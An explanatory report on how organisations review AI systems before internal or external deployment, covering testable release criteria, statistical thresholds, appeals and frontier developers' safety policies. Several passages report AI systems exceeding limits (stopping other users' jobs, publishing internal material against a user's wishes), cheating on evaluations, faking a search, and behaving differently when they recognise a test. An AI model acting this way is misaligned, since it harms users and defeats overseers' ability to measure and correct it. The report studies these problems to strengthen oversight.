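# Release criteria, decision authority, written refusals and appeals in internal AI deployment review

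## What is decided in an internal AI deployment review?

An internal AI deployment review is an organisation's examination of an AI system before releasing it to customers or letting staff use it. A company that trains large language models may hold one before a launch, a hospital before its doctors start using a program that reads scans, and a bank before it uses a model to score loan applications. The reviewers form a review board, though the organisation may call it something else. The board either decides on the proposal or advises whoever does.

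Outsiders usually see only the result of the review, and they may not see even that if the system is for staff. Whether people who didn't make the decision can check it or get it changed depends on how the organisation runs the review.

### From proposal to later checks

Reviews differ in detail, but most follow the usual steps of risk management. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides these into planning, identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them against criteria, and reducing them. If the evaluation finds the risk too high, the organisation adds protections and evaluates again.

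A team starts by proposing a system for a particular purpose and specifying who will use it and what data and tools it can access. The proposal should also cover foreseeable misuse, though according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The release criteria, which are the conditions the system must meet before anyone may deploy it, should be set at this stage too.

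The next step is to sort systems by risk, so that a tool for summarising meetings gets less scrutiny than one that ranks job applicants. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners, three of whom said that their reviews grew stricter as the risk rose. A system wrongly labelled low-risk may skip most of the remaining review.

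The organisation then tests the system. The European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, calls for testing high-risk systems against predefined metrics before deployment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these provisions into questions for organisations, including whether the test conditions resembled the setting in which the system will run.

The testers' findings go into a recommendation, and often different people make the decision. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), which is for makers of medical AI, proposes a formal go/no-go meeting where everyone involved seeks consensus on whether the work is "good enough" to deploy, with leaders present who have the authority to decide. An approval may carry conditions, and later checks show whether the system behaves in use as it did in the tests.

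Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an unusually full account of one such review. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as evaluations during training suggested that it was ready. Because this model showed signs of a large jump in capability, the company kept it out of its agentic tools, in which a model runs commands by itself, for 24 hours. During that time, a team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. The team replayed a week of real internal coding requests, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

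The 24-hour window missed the most serious incidents that followed. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped every similar job, including those of other users. Another posted internal technical material on a public page against the user's wishes. Monitoring after the approval caught these problems. In a later retrospective, the company concluded that its automated auditor could not easily imitate very long working sessions, that a small test group could not reproduce the variety of real use, and that the 24-hour limit focused attention on blatant failures. The company still considered the window worthwhile and said it would repeat it.

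### Approve, approve with conditions, defer or refuse

A review can end in four ways. Approval lets the team go ahead as proposed. Conditional approval lets it go ahead within limits, such as fewer users, less access to tools, or a requirement that a person sign off each action. Deferral postpones the decision until a date or an event, such as a repeat of a failed test. Refusal denies permission for the proposal as it stands. None of these outcomes is necessarily final, since an organisation can also withdraw a system it has already deployed.

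Anthropic gave several of these answers for Mythos Preview. Staff could use it, and selected partners that maintain important software could use it only for cybersecurity work. The general public could not use it because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Reviewers therefore decide on a particular use of a system, and their approval of one use settles little about the next. Anthropic also noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written safety framework, had not required it to withhold the model from general release, so that refusal came from judgement outside the formal criteria.

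Deferral has become more common at the same company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused general release of new ones. It had also announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. A wait of fixed length is easy to check, but a deferral with no date or event attached can work as a refusal for which nobody has to give reasons.

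### Why internal use is also deployment

Internal deployment means use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, whether or not the system is also released publicly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) uses a narrower definition, counting only systems available exclusively to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) objects that this excludes models that do safety-critical work inside a company but are also available to customers. The objection seems right for the purposes of review, since public release does not make a model that writes a company's training code any safer in that role.

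*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives several reasons to treat the move to in-house use as a real decision rather than a rehearsal for launch. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may be able to change code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do, and employees may be able to rewrite its instructions. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes how a model with powerful access could cause harm by tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

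Internal use also produces fewer warnings of problems, because no customers complain and no outside researchers probe the system. There may be no obvious moment for a decision, because a company can retrain and reconnect an internal system continuously, without a product's version numbers and release dates. Someone therefore has to specify in advance which changes reopen the review.

Legal coverage of internal deployment is uneven. Kwon and Casper read California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both aimed at frontier developers, as explicitly covering internal use but leaving key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would allow enforcement only after a developer releases a system externally.

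### Building a model and putting one to use

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can remedy a problem by retraining the model, adding safeguards, restricting access or not releasing the model outside the company. Its decision also affects everyone who later builds on the model.

Most organisations that review AI buy their models from a vendor. A hospital or recruitment firm can choose where to use a purchased model, what data to give it and whether a person checks the output, or it can decline to use the model at all. But the buyer did not see the training and relies heavily on what the vendor provides. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* therefore includes a question about which model documentation, usage limits and evaluation results the organisation holds and has worked into its own risk management. An organisation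 that builds its own model has better evidence, and its staff's use of that model counts as internal deployment, even if the model only predicts missed appointments.

The two groups overlap. Ziosi and colleagues point out that firms such as Microsoft and Google both build models and provide services on top of them, and that a customer that fine-tunes a bought model (trains it further on its own data) is partly a producer. They find no standard way to list what a system depends on or who is responsible for each part, so a board may approve a product without knowing everything that is in it.

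### Evaluable and contestable decisions

A deployment decision is evaluable if an outsider can check whether it followed from the criteria and the evidence. The outsider can be an auditor or a regulator bound to confidentiality, or a colleague from another department, but they need a record to check. The records listed in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) include documented thresholds for deployment, unredacted minutes showing what challenges people raised, and raw logs from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

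A decision that outsiders can evaluate can still be wrong. Readers of the Mythos Preview account can follow how the findings led to the recommendation, and can see afterwards what the tests missed. But Anthropic's description of the set-up does not specify a result that would have kept the block in place. Readers can check that the company tested the model and that leaders looked at the outcome, but they cannot so easily check whether the evidence made approval necessary. A criterion such as "good enough" leaves outsiders with the same difficulty.

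A decision is contestable if someone with a recognised right to ask (standing) can get it reconsidered. The refused team is the obvious candidate for standing, but employees who object to an approval and people the system will affect may also be candidates.

Writers on AI more often use "contestability" for challenges to a system's outputs than for challenges to an organisation's choice to run the system at all. The *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) uses the term for the ability of users and affected people to question an AI system's decisions, as when an applicant disputes an automated rejection. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of challenge because justifying a model for a whole population may require different information from explaining one person's result.

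Some of this work still applies to internal deployment review. Under the standard in the same paper, a challenger can open a review by showing a serious possibility of error, without proving the error itself. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking "recourse", where a person accepts the decision as correct and changes their circumstances to get a better one. A team that repairs a fault and resubmits its system is seeking recourse, while one that says the board misread the test results is contesting the refusal. If the organisation offers only resubmission, the second team has no way to contest the decision.

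### How the four features depend on one another

Four features of a review bear on whether its decisions are evaluable and contestable:

- testable criteria, stated precisely enough that two competent people with the same evidence would agree whether the system met them;
- a remit, which sets out the systems, decisions and grounds over which the board has authority;
- a written refusal, which denies permission and gives the reasons;
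- an appeal, in which someone other than the original decision-maker reconsiders the decision.

Release criteria, decision authority, written refusals and appeals are each of limited use alone. Suppose a team wants to let a coding agent change a company's live payment software, and the only criterion is that the agent be "sufficiently secure". If the board refuses, it can write little more than that the agent is not sufficiently secure. The person who hears the appeal then has nothing to test and can only replace the board's impression with their own.

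Suppose the criterion is that, in 200 test sessions, the agent must never obtain a password that nobody gave it. Whoever refuses deployment can name the session in which the agent failed. The team can reply that the password was in the instructions for that session, and the appeal reviewer can check the log.

Appeals also depend on the board's written remit. If the remit covers only security and the board gives cost as a further reason for refusal, a reviewer can strike out that reason. Without a written remit, nobody can say whether the board overstepped, or even whether its "no" was a decision or advice. Appeals help expose errors, since without them a board may misapply even a precise criterion for years before anybody notices.

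How much explanation people need to challenge a decision is debatable. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) reports that design and policy frameworks treat explanation as what makes contesting possible, whereas *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) holds that people can contest decisions without fully understanding how they were made. Both can be true of a deployment review. A team doesn't need to know much about the board's reasoning to complain that the board never opened its test report, but it does need the board's reasons to argue that the board drew the wrong conclusion from the report.

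### What is still unknown about deployment decisions

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have become more open about external releases in recent years, but that far less is known about the factors and procedures they use to decide on internal deployment. They list ensuring transparency and rigorous internal governance around these decisions as an open problem, and class it as a shortcoming in implementation, a category for problems that persist even though people broadly agree on what to do.

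Other gaps affect both external and internal decisions. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should prevent deployment of a system whose other risks are all acceptable. Cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical and highly uncertain decisions, and the alternatives are largely untested on frontier AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Government, industry and researchers support safety cases, but the method comes from mature engineering fields and cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues therefore leave open when a safety case is the right way to justify a deployment.

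For internal decisions, the survey relies on Stix and colleagues, who wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" and acknowledged a significant information gap about what companies do. That judgement is now dated, because Anthropic has since described its 24-hour check and four companies have shared information with an outside evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

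These disclosures give more detail about how companies use their models than about how they decide to deploy them. Charnock and colleagues still find no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models, and they propose questions for developers to answer. The governance questions include which uses the company prohibits, who has access and how it revises its practices, but not who approved the deployment or against which criterion. A developer could therefore answer every question without revealing whether anyone had the power to refuse the deployment.

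## What makes a release criterion testable?

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what has to happen next. Hospital policy requires the assistant to be "acceptably accurate". This criterion is not testable because it does not define an error or set a limit on how many are allowed.

### The parts of a criterion

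To make the criterion testable, the hospital has to settle seven things. One way of doing so is this:

| Part | "Acceptably accurate", rewritten |
|---|---|
| Property | Serious omissions: the draft leaves out a new diagnosis, a changed medicine, an allergy or a follow-up appointment that appears in the patient's record |
| Test and conditions | A random sample of 600 of last month's discharges from all wards, using the version and settings that staff will use, before any doctor edits the draft |
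| Threshold | Fewer than 1% of summaries have a serious omission |
| Confidence | The one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is below 1% |
| Who measures | Two doctors from outside the project team check each draft against the record, and a third settles disagreements |
| Date fixed | 1 March, before anyone draws the sample |
| What follows | After a fail, staff may not use the assistant, and any repaired version faces a new sample. If more than 30 records are too incomplete to score, the result is unclear: the assistant stays out of use and the hospital repeats the test |

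The choice of property needs care, because two reasonable measures of the same thing can give very different numbers. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, discusses this for availability. A service with a target of 99.99% can be down for up to 52.56 minutes a year. But some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running, so Google measures the share of requests that succeed rather than the time the service is up. The hospital's testers could likewise count omissions per summary or per fact. If each summary should contain twenty important facts, one omission in every hundred summaries is one in 2,000 facts, so a team could report either 1% or 0.05% for the same performance.

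NIST's *Measure*, part of a US government playbook on managing AI risk, recommends that organisations define acceptable limits and the correction to make when a system exceeds them, and that they use separate testing teams. It also recommends checking whether a measurement from one setting holds in another, since an assistant that does well on short surgical stays may do badly on elderly patients with six conditions. Organisations should also record which metrics they considered and rejected, and justify leaving any known risk unmeasured. For example, the hospital's criterion covers omissions but not invented facts, and a record of that choice would let an outsider question it.

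Whether 1% is the right limit is a separate judgement about how much harm the hospital will tolerate, perhaps informed by how often its own doctors leave things out.

### Why four omissions in 600 is a fail

Suppose the doctors find serious omissions in four of the 600 summaries. The rate of 0.67% is below the limit, but the assistant still fails because the 600 summaries are only a sample, and a considerably worse assistant could have had the same result by luck.

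The upper bound measures how much worse. It is the true rate p at which a sample of 600 would contain four or fewer omissions only 5% of the time. In symbols, p solves

Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(600, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(600 − k) = 0.05,

where C(600, k) is the number of ways to choose which k summaries have the omissions. The answer is about 1.5%. At that rate the doctors would expect to find about nine omissions, and they would find as few as four only one time in twenty. The bound is "one-sided" because the hospital only wants to know how bad the assistant might be.

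The doctors have not shown that the assistant is unsafe. The same method gives a lower bound of about 0.2%, so the true rate could be below 1% or above it. The criterion puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to deploy. If the board had instead promised to refuse only when testers showed a rate above 1%, it would have to approve the assistant on the same evidence.

The board can work out the passing score beforehand. With 600 summaries, the assistant may have at most one serious omission, because one gives a bound of about 0.8% and two give a bound just over 1%. With four omissions, it would pass only if the sample had at least 913 summaries.

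These figures assume that omissions occur independently. If the assistant cannot read one ward's record format, its errors will cluster, and 600 summaries will contain less information than the formula assumes.

### The rule of three

If the doctors found no omissions at all, a smaller sample would be enough. When the true rate is p, each summary has a probability of 1 − p of being free of serious omissions, so n summaries in a row are free of them with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the hospital needs that probability to be 5% or less:

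(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the required sample is about 3/p. For a rate of 1%, that is 300 summaries (the exact figure is 299). If n cases produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule of three is a useful check on claims that nothing has gone wrong so far. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital that has too few beds with heart monitors, so it moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to ordinary beds. After six months, none of 100 patients has come to harm. By the rule, the true rate of harm could still be about 3%.

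### Wrongly passing and wrongly failing

A test that allows no failures often rejects good systems. Suppose an assistant has a true omission rate of 0.5%, half the limit. Its chance of producing 300 summaries without an omission is 0.995^300, or about 22%, so the hospital would reject it nearly four times out of five. Even an assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time.

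The hospital could relax the test by allowing one omission in 300. The good assistant would then pass 56% of the time, but an assistant with a true rate of 1%, which ought to fail, would pass 20% of the time instead of 5%. At a fixed sample size, the hospital can make wrong fails rarer only by making wrong passes more common. A larger sample eases the conflict, as these figures for the 95% criterion show:

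| Summaries tested | Most omissions allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% | 22% |
| 600 | 1 | 1.7% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.9% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 3.8% | 79% |

Increasing the test from 300 summaries to 600 doesn't make the good assistant more likely to pass, because omissions come in whole numbers and the number allowed rises only from zero to one. A test of 2,000 makes it much more likely to pass, but if two doctors each check every summary and each check takes ten minutes, they would need more than 600 hours in total.

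Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The harm from wrong fails is easy to overlook. Google Cloud (2018) reports from experience that when developers keep building during a freeze on releases, the changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable once the freeze ends. In the hospital, a wrong fail leaves busy doctors writing summaries by hand, and they omit things too. Where a wrong pass could do severe or irreversible harm, a board may reasonably demand 99% confidence instead, which takes 459 cases without a failure.

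### Absolute limits and "no worse than the previous version"

When a new version replaces an old one, the organisation may prefer to require that it be no worse. The organisation then doesn't have to agree on an acceptable failure rate, and it can compare the new version with the old one's record in use. But this criterion also allows the new version to keep the old one's faults. If the old assistant left something serious out of 3% of summaries, the new one could do the same and still pass.

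"No worse" also needs a margin, because no finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal. Without a margin, a team can report "no statistically significant difference", which is easier to achieve with a smaller test. Even with a margin, small declines can add up over several releases. If each version may be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, five releases can raise the omission rate from 0.5% to 1.5% without any of them failing.

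The old version's record may not be stable either. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured misbehaviour by successive OpenAI models in real ChatGPT conversations. Rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions during that time complicate the comparison. A developer could therefore influence the result by choosing which weeks of the old version's deployment to compare with, so the criterion should specify those weeks in advance.

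An absolute limit avoids these problems but can block an improvement. If the old assistant's rate is 3% and the new one's is 1.5%, a 1% limit keeps the worse assistant in use. It seems best to have both an absolute limit and a comparison, with a rule for when they conflict.

### Ruling a danger out and establishing it

Omissions in summaries are common enough to count, but some criteria concern whether a system can do something dangerous at all, such as break into a computer network. One genuine success establishes that it can, while even a hundred failed attempts show only that these testers did not get it to succeed with the methods and time they had.

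*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that behave differently under test. A finding that a model can do something still holds, at least for the test conditions, but a finding that it rarely does something may not carry over to real use. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes (pursues hidden aims) in 5% of test runs, and the safety claim is that it does so in at most 10% of real cases. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when the situation looks like a test, the real rate is 25%, well over the limit, even though the model passes the test.

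Tests meant to establish a danger can mislead too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat in tests of hacking ability, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. A model that cheats may appear to have a skill it lacks, so the institute's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results. A criterion that relies on such tests should count only success by permitted means and specify who checks. It should also record how hard the testers tried, because a board can't otherwise judge how much weight to give a failure to find the danger. Frontier developers' capability thresholds, the levels at which they say stronger protections are needed, raise the same problem.

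### Google's error budgets

A release criterion that Google published for ordinary software has nearly all the parts in the hospital's table. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets it out for an invented mobile game. The target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, and the remaining 0.1% is the "error budget". If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail.

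Releases go ahead as long as the service meets its target. If it exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its target. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural error caused the overrun, but may continue with new features if the cause was, for example, a company-wide network fault. When a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must hold a postmortem, an inquiry into what went wrong, and commit to at least one top-priority repair. Anyone who disputes the calculation or the required action can take the dispute to the chief technology officer. The document also names its author and approver and sets a date, about a year later, for revisiting the policy.

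Thurgood's game is only an illustration, but Google Cloud describes the escalation steps in a real Google team's policy. Automated alerts warn the engineers responsible for reliability, who call in the developers if they need help. If the 30-day budget runs out and nobody has found the root cause, the reliability engineers block releases. Google Cloud recommends measuring over a rolling period so that the response depends less on the date of an outage. If the budget reset each calendar month, an outage on the 30th would have almost no consequences for the team.

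An error budget counts failures in real use, so a team cannot pass by preparing for a test. This works because a failed request shows up in a log at once and usually does little harm. If a discharge summary omits an allergy, the error may be discovered months later or never, and a hospital shouldn't have to use up a budget of such errors before it acts. An error budget also can't guide a first release, because there are no past failures to count.

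### Optimising for the measure

Once a number decides whether a system may go into use, people work to improve that number, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. The hospital's assistant could avoid nearly all omissions by copying the entire patient record into every summary, but no family doctor would have time to read the result. The hospital would need more criteria, perhaps on length and false statements, and the team would then work to improve its results on those too.

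A team can also pass by repeating the test. An assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test. If the team may try ten times, with a new sample each time and no real change to the assistant, its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. So besides requiring a new sample for each repaired version, the hospital needs to limit the number of attempts or demand stronger evidence at each one, and to keep the results of every attempt.

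The threshold can move as well. After seeing four omissions in 600, someone may suggest that one of them was minor, or that 95% confidence is excessive for a drafting tool. With the same four omissions, the tool would pass at 70% confidence. These suggestions can be sincere and even correct, since people often notice a bad definition only when they try to apply it. But someone who knows the result can always find a criterion that gives the answer they want. If the hospital changes the criterion, it should keep the original failure on record and apply the new criterion to a new sample.

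### Models that recognise tests

Recent AI models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three proprietary model families, the newest model did best. These figures measure how well models can detect tests when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted.

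A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a release decision only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

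Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a larger effect in a newer Anthropic model. On one artificial task, the model took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the preceding version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The post describes this as tentative work done in a couple of days.

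A board that knows only that a model recognises tests doesn't know whether to adjust its score up or down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the company's report on another recent model. Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of being tested shaped something the model did, but gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Running the same test more times would not provide that estimate. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that two models can have the same average score even though one behaves identically in tests and in use and the other behaves in opposite ways in the two settings.

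### Fresh samples, fixed criteria and independent measurement

One way to make a test harder for a model to recognise is to build it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted the misbehaviour. A model asked to pick out the tests flagged about 5% of these simulated conversations, much the same as for real ones, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs from every standard test they tried.

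For one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers also fixed their graders and forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although the method included an improvement made after the model's release. One of their three preregistered hypotheses was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and an audit of real conversations found none. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low requires about 100,000 conversations with no instances, and graders that would detect one.

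The failures were easy to see because the researchers had recorded their forecasts in advance. They had predicted that their method would be more accurate than simply assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model, and the results did not support this. One misbehaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common in use as they had forecast. If they had chosen their hypotheses after seeing the results, they could have reported only the successes.

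Sampling real conversations does little to rule out rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Organisations still need testers to search for such failures, even if models detect the testing.

Independent measurement is harder to arrange for a frontier developer than for a hospital. OpenAI's researchers were forecasting the behaviour of their own company's models, and outsiders do not have its users' conversations. When the researchers repeated the test on a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside evaluator could therefore run a rougher version of the same test. A hospital that buys its assistant already holds the patient records. Once the vendor has delivered the final version, the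 hospital can draw the 600 cases itself and have its own doctors score them, so the vendor cannot tune the assistant to the sample.

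## How testable are the criteria of frontier AI developers?

Frontier developers set out most of their release criteria in published safety policies. Usually, if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have stronger protections in place before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, as a shared feature of these policies, a related commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections are ready.

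To check a decision made under such a policy, an outsider needs to know whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the protections were good enough. Both are harder to establish than the accuracy of a discharge summary, where a hospital can count omissions. Nobody can count the biological attacks that a model would have made possible, so developers test for signs of the danger, and the decision depends a good deal on how they interpret the results.

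### Anthropic's first two versions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had several parts of a testable criterion. Anthropic specified its evaluations in advance, with approval from its board, and promised to repeat them every three months. The policy also required a buffer, so that the tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of being dangerous.

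Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped the prespecified tests and instead required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. An affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the company, as the 95% bound did on the hospital's project team. But "sufficiently far" has no numerical definition, so two people could read the same case and disagree about whether it succeeds.

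Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
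- The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

The third is the most serious, because a dangerous model can pass a test that doesn't draw out its full ability. Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal.

Anthropic could find these shortfalls because its rules were specific enough to check compliance against. It concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and more flexible policies. The new version extended the interval from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much further progress would add. Anthropic had decent reasons for both changes, having found that the three-month deadline rushed its testers and that nobody could predict the buffer with confidence. But a reviewer could not have identified the fourth shortfall under the new rules, because they no longer set a standard to measure it against.

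Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand, and it first put ASL-3 protections into effect the same month. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the risk the standard addressed. That may be right, but narrowing a standard in the month an organisation first has to meet it invites the suspicion that it couldn't meet the original. Outsiders can at least see the timing in the published changelog.

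### Version 3.0 and the "strong argument"

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. The threshold then in force was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold.

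Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the entry-level threshold. The closest replacements cover AI systems with the opportunity to commit high-stakes sabotage, and systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

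Version 3.0 asks for a "strong argument" at each threshold. For the lower of its two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons, the developer should argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. The property and the relevant users are fairly clear, but there is no figure for "significantly", no level of confidence and no test. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty in the policy itself, warning that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, which is the kind of disagreement a testable criterion is supposed to rule out.

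The consequences of missing the standard changed as well. Under version 2.0, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In version 3.0, the strong arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them alone. It commits to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors. Version 3.1, from April, adds that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this gives no one else grounds to insist on a pause.

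Outsiders can still check whether Anthropic follows the procedures in version 3.0. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a discussion of what that model changes within 30 days of the determination. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress on them. By April it had met two, including one to launch some ambitious research projects on security. It is easy to check whether a project has launched, but a launch is weak evidence of how secure the company is.

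Anthropic issued two more versions in the spring. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, a larger role in the outside review of the Risk Reports. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger Anthropic had in mind. There were now four versions in about three months, so anyone checking a decision has to find out which version applied when it was made.

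### Two readings of the AI research threshold

Under version 3.0, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole would advance twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. Version 3.1 adopted the first meaning.

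A simple example shows how far apart the readings are. Suppose that half of AI progress comes from researchers' ideas and half from bigger computers. If a model doubles what researchers produce and the supply of computers grows as before, total progress rises by a factor of

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

The model has crossed the threshold on the second reading but is well short of it on the first. To double total progress, it would have to triple the researchers' contribution. The definition also determined, among other things, when outside review of a Risk Report became compulsory and when the commitments about competitors applied.

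Anthropic said the correction did not significantly change the substance of the policy, and the company may simply have written down what it had always meant. Still, outside readers noticed the ambiguity after the company had missed it in drafting. They could do so because the criterion was specific enough to have two definite meanings. AI progress remains hard to measure under version 3.1, because there is no agreed unit for it and a model's contribution has to be estimated against what would have happened without the model.

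### OpenAI's thresholds and "holistic judgment"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. High models need safeguards before deployment, and Critical ones need them during development too.

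The most precise of these thresholds concerns self-improvement. A model is Critical if it produces a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Someone with access to the company's records could make a reasonable attempt to check this. But OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, because nobody can confirm it until the acceleration has lasted for months. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which might give earlier warning, but people could disagree much more about whether a model qualifies.

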